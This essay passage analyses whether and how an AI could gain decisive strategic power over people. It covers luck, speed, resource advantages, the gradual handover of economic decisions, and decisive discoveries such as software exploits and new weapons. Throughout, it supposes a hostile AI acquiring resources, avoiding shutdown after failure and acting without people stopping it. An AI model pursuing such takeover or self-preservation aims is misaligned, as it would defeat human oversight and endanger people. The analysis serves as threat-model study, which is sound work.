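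By this definition, an agent has to carry out its plans, not just give excellent advice, so its strategic ability depends partly on its money, contacts and access to computers. The same model could be harmless on a laptop but dangerous if it controlled ten billion dollars. An agent in a perfect simulation with no connection to the outside would have no strategic power, however clever it was.

It is useful to separate this threshold from general intelligence because an AI could reach it without being better than people at everything. It might still be bad at plumbing or poetry, for example. An AI could also improve at AI research for a long time without reaching the threshold, because it would be learning about people mostly from records rather than by dealing with them.

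As people get better tools, the threshold for an independent AI rises. *Possible principles of superagency* predicts that the most capable actors in the near term will be people assisted by AI, because people still have a few qualities that are vital to acting effectively and that AI hasn't fully acquired. Barak and Edelman argue that an independent AI would have to beat people who use AI tools. But it could use most of the same tools, so they may do little to keep people ahead.

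Even once defined, the threshold is hard to measure, because no test shows which human group is best at strategy and people wouldn't agree to fight each other to find out. They would have to judge from partial evidence, such as an AI's performance in business, negotiation and unfamiliar games, and might realise only afterwards that it had passed the threshold.

### Human strategists have no verifier either

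One argument is that the lack of a verifier doesn't favour humans, because generals and politicians can't test their plans on the real opponent any more than an AI can. So an AI only has to be better at strategy than people, not good by some absolute standard.

This objection is right that strategic skill doesn't require a cheap verifier, at least up to the best human level. Some people are much better strategists than others, and none of them learned from a cheap verifier for war. But they have spent their lives competing and cooperating with other people, and they inherit instincts from ancestors who did the same. An AI has to get its understanding of people from other sources, mostly text and conversation.

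A lead in skill also matters less when luck has a large effect. Suppose an AI's skill is 5 points higher than its opponent's, luck adds a normally distributed amount that averages 0, and the AI wins if the total is above 0. If the standard deviation of luck is 2 points, the AI wins 99 per cent of the time. If it is 10 points, the AI wins 69 per cent of the time. That is still a large advantage, but an AI that would be shut down after a failure might not want to risk it.

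Luck largely cancels out over many small contests. If the AI has the same 5-point lead in each of 25 independent contests, and the total score decides the winner, its chance of winning rises from 69 to 99 per cent. A modest strategic advantage would therefore be most dangerous in long competitions for money, customers or influence, where no single defeat is decisive.

### Winning without a clever plan

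In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 military aircraft and Japan about 28,000. With that lead, American commanders didn't need a series of brilliant surprises. An AI with a large enough advantage in speed, numbers or resources might not need them either.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagines a version of himself who thinks and acts a thousand times faster than everyone else. He doubts that even the United States government could control this person. If the government took a week to respond, he would have the equivalent of 19 years to prepare. His plans could be ordinary, because he could notice a mistake and correct it before anyone else had reacted.

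Aguirre imagines himself sped up physically as well as mentally, but software can't speed up the outside world. A factory still takes months to build, and an opponent still takes days to answer a message. Thinking for 19 years about how that opponent will react may also add little if the first assumption was wrong. Similarly, a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Speed and numbers help most in computer networks, where action is also fast, and less where people and machines have to move.

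A hostile AI would start without factories or soldiers and would have to get them from people, which may also require strategy. But people might hand them over without any conflict. If companies and governments each find it profitable to let AI make more of their decisions, AI systems could end up controlling most of the economy without any of them having planned it. The lack of a verifier for strategic plans would not prevent this.

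### Discoveries that could decide a conflict

Some problems within a war have cheap verifiers. To read messages encrypted with Germany's Enigma machine, British codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message probably contained. An electromechanical device called a bombe then tested possible Enigma settings and rejected those that contradicted the guess. It could test all 17,576 starting positions of a set of three rotors in about 20 minutes. The codebreakers then tried the remaining settings on the message and knew a setting was right if it produced readable German.

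The results gave the Allies an advantage in many campaigns, although the search needed no theory of German strategy. A modern equivalent would be an AI that found serious flaws in widely used software faster than anyone could repair them. This problem is similar to those that evolutionary code search already handles, since a program can check whether an attack works on a copy of the software. Finding such flaws is therefore the most direct way success with verifiers could matter in a conflict.

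Physical weapons are harder to check. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He accepts that AI could speed up the work, but doubts that a model could design a better drone from start to finish without advice from soldiers or the experience of seeing prototypes crash. A test range can measure a drone's speed and payload, but the drone's value in war also depends on how the enemy responds, such as by jamming its radio link.

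But if a weapon is powerful enough, the enemy's response hardly matters at first. American scientists tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped one on Nagasaki 24 days later. The test was expensive, but its result was clear, and Japan had no defence. An AI that made an equally large advance could win a conflict with very little strategic skill. It would still have to build the weapon, and building the atomic bomb took an enormous industrial effort. A hostile AI would also have to do this without people stopping it.

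A country with a far more powerful weapon can still be challenged. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. American leaders weren't willing to accept the deaths and political consequences that using the bombs would have caused. An AI that didn't care about such consequences would be less restrained, but it might still depend on people to run its power stations and repair its computers. If so, it would need a strategy for keeping their cooperation.
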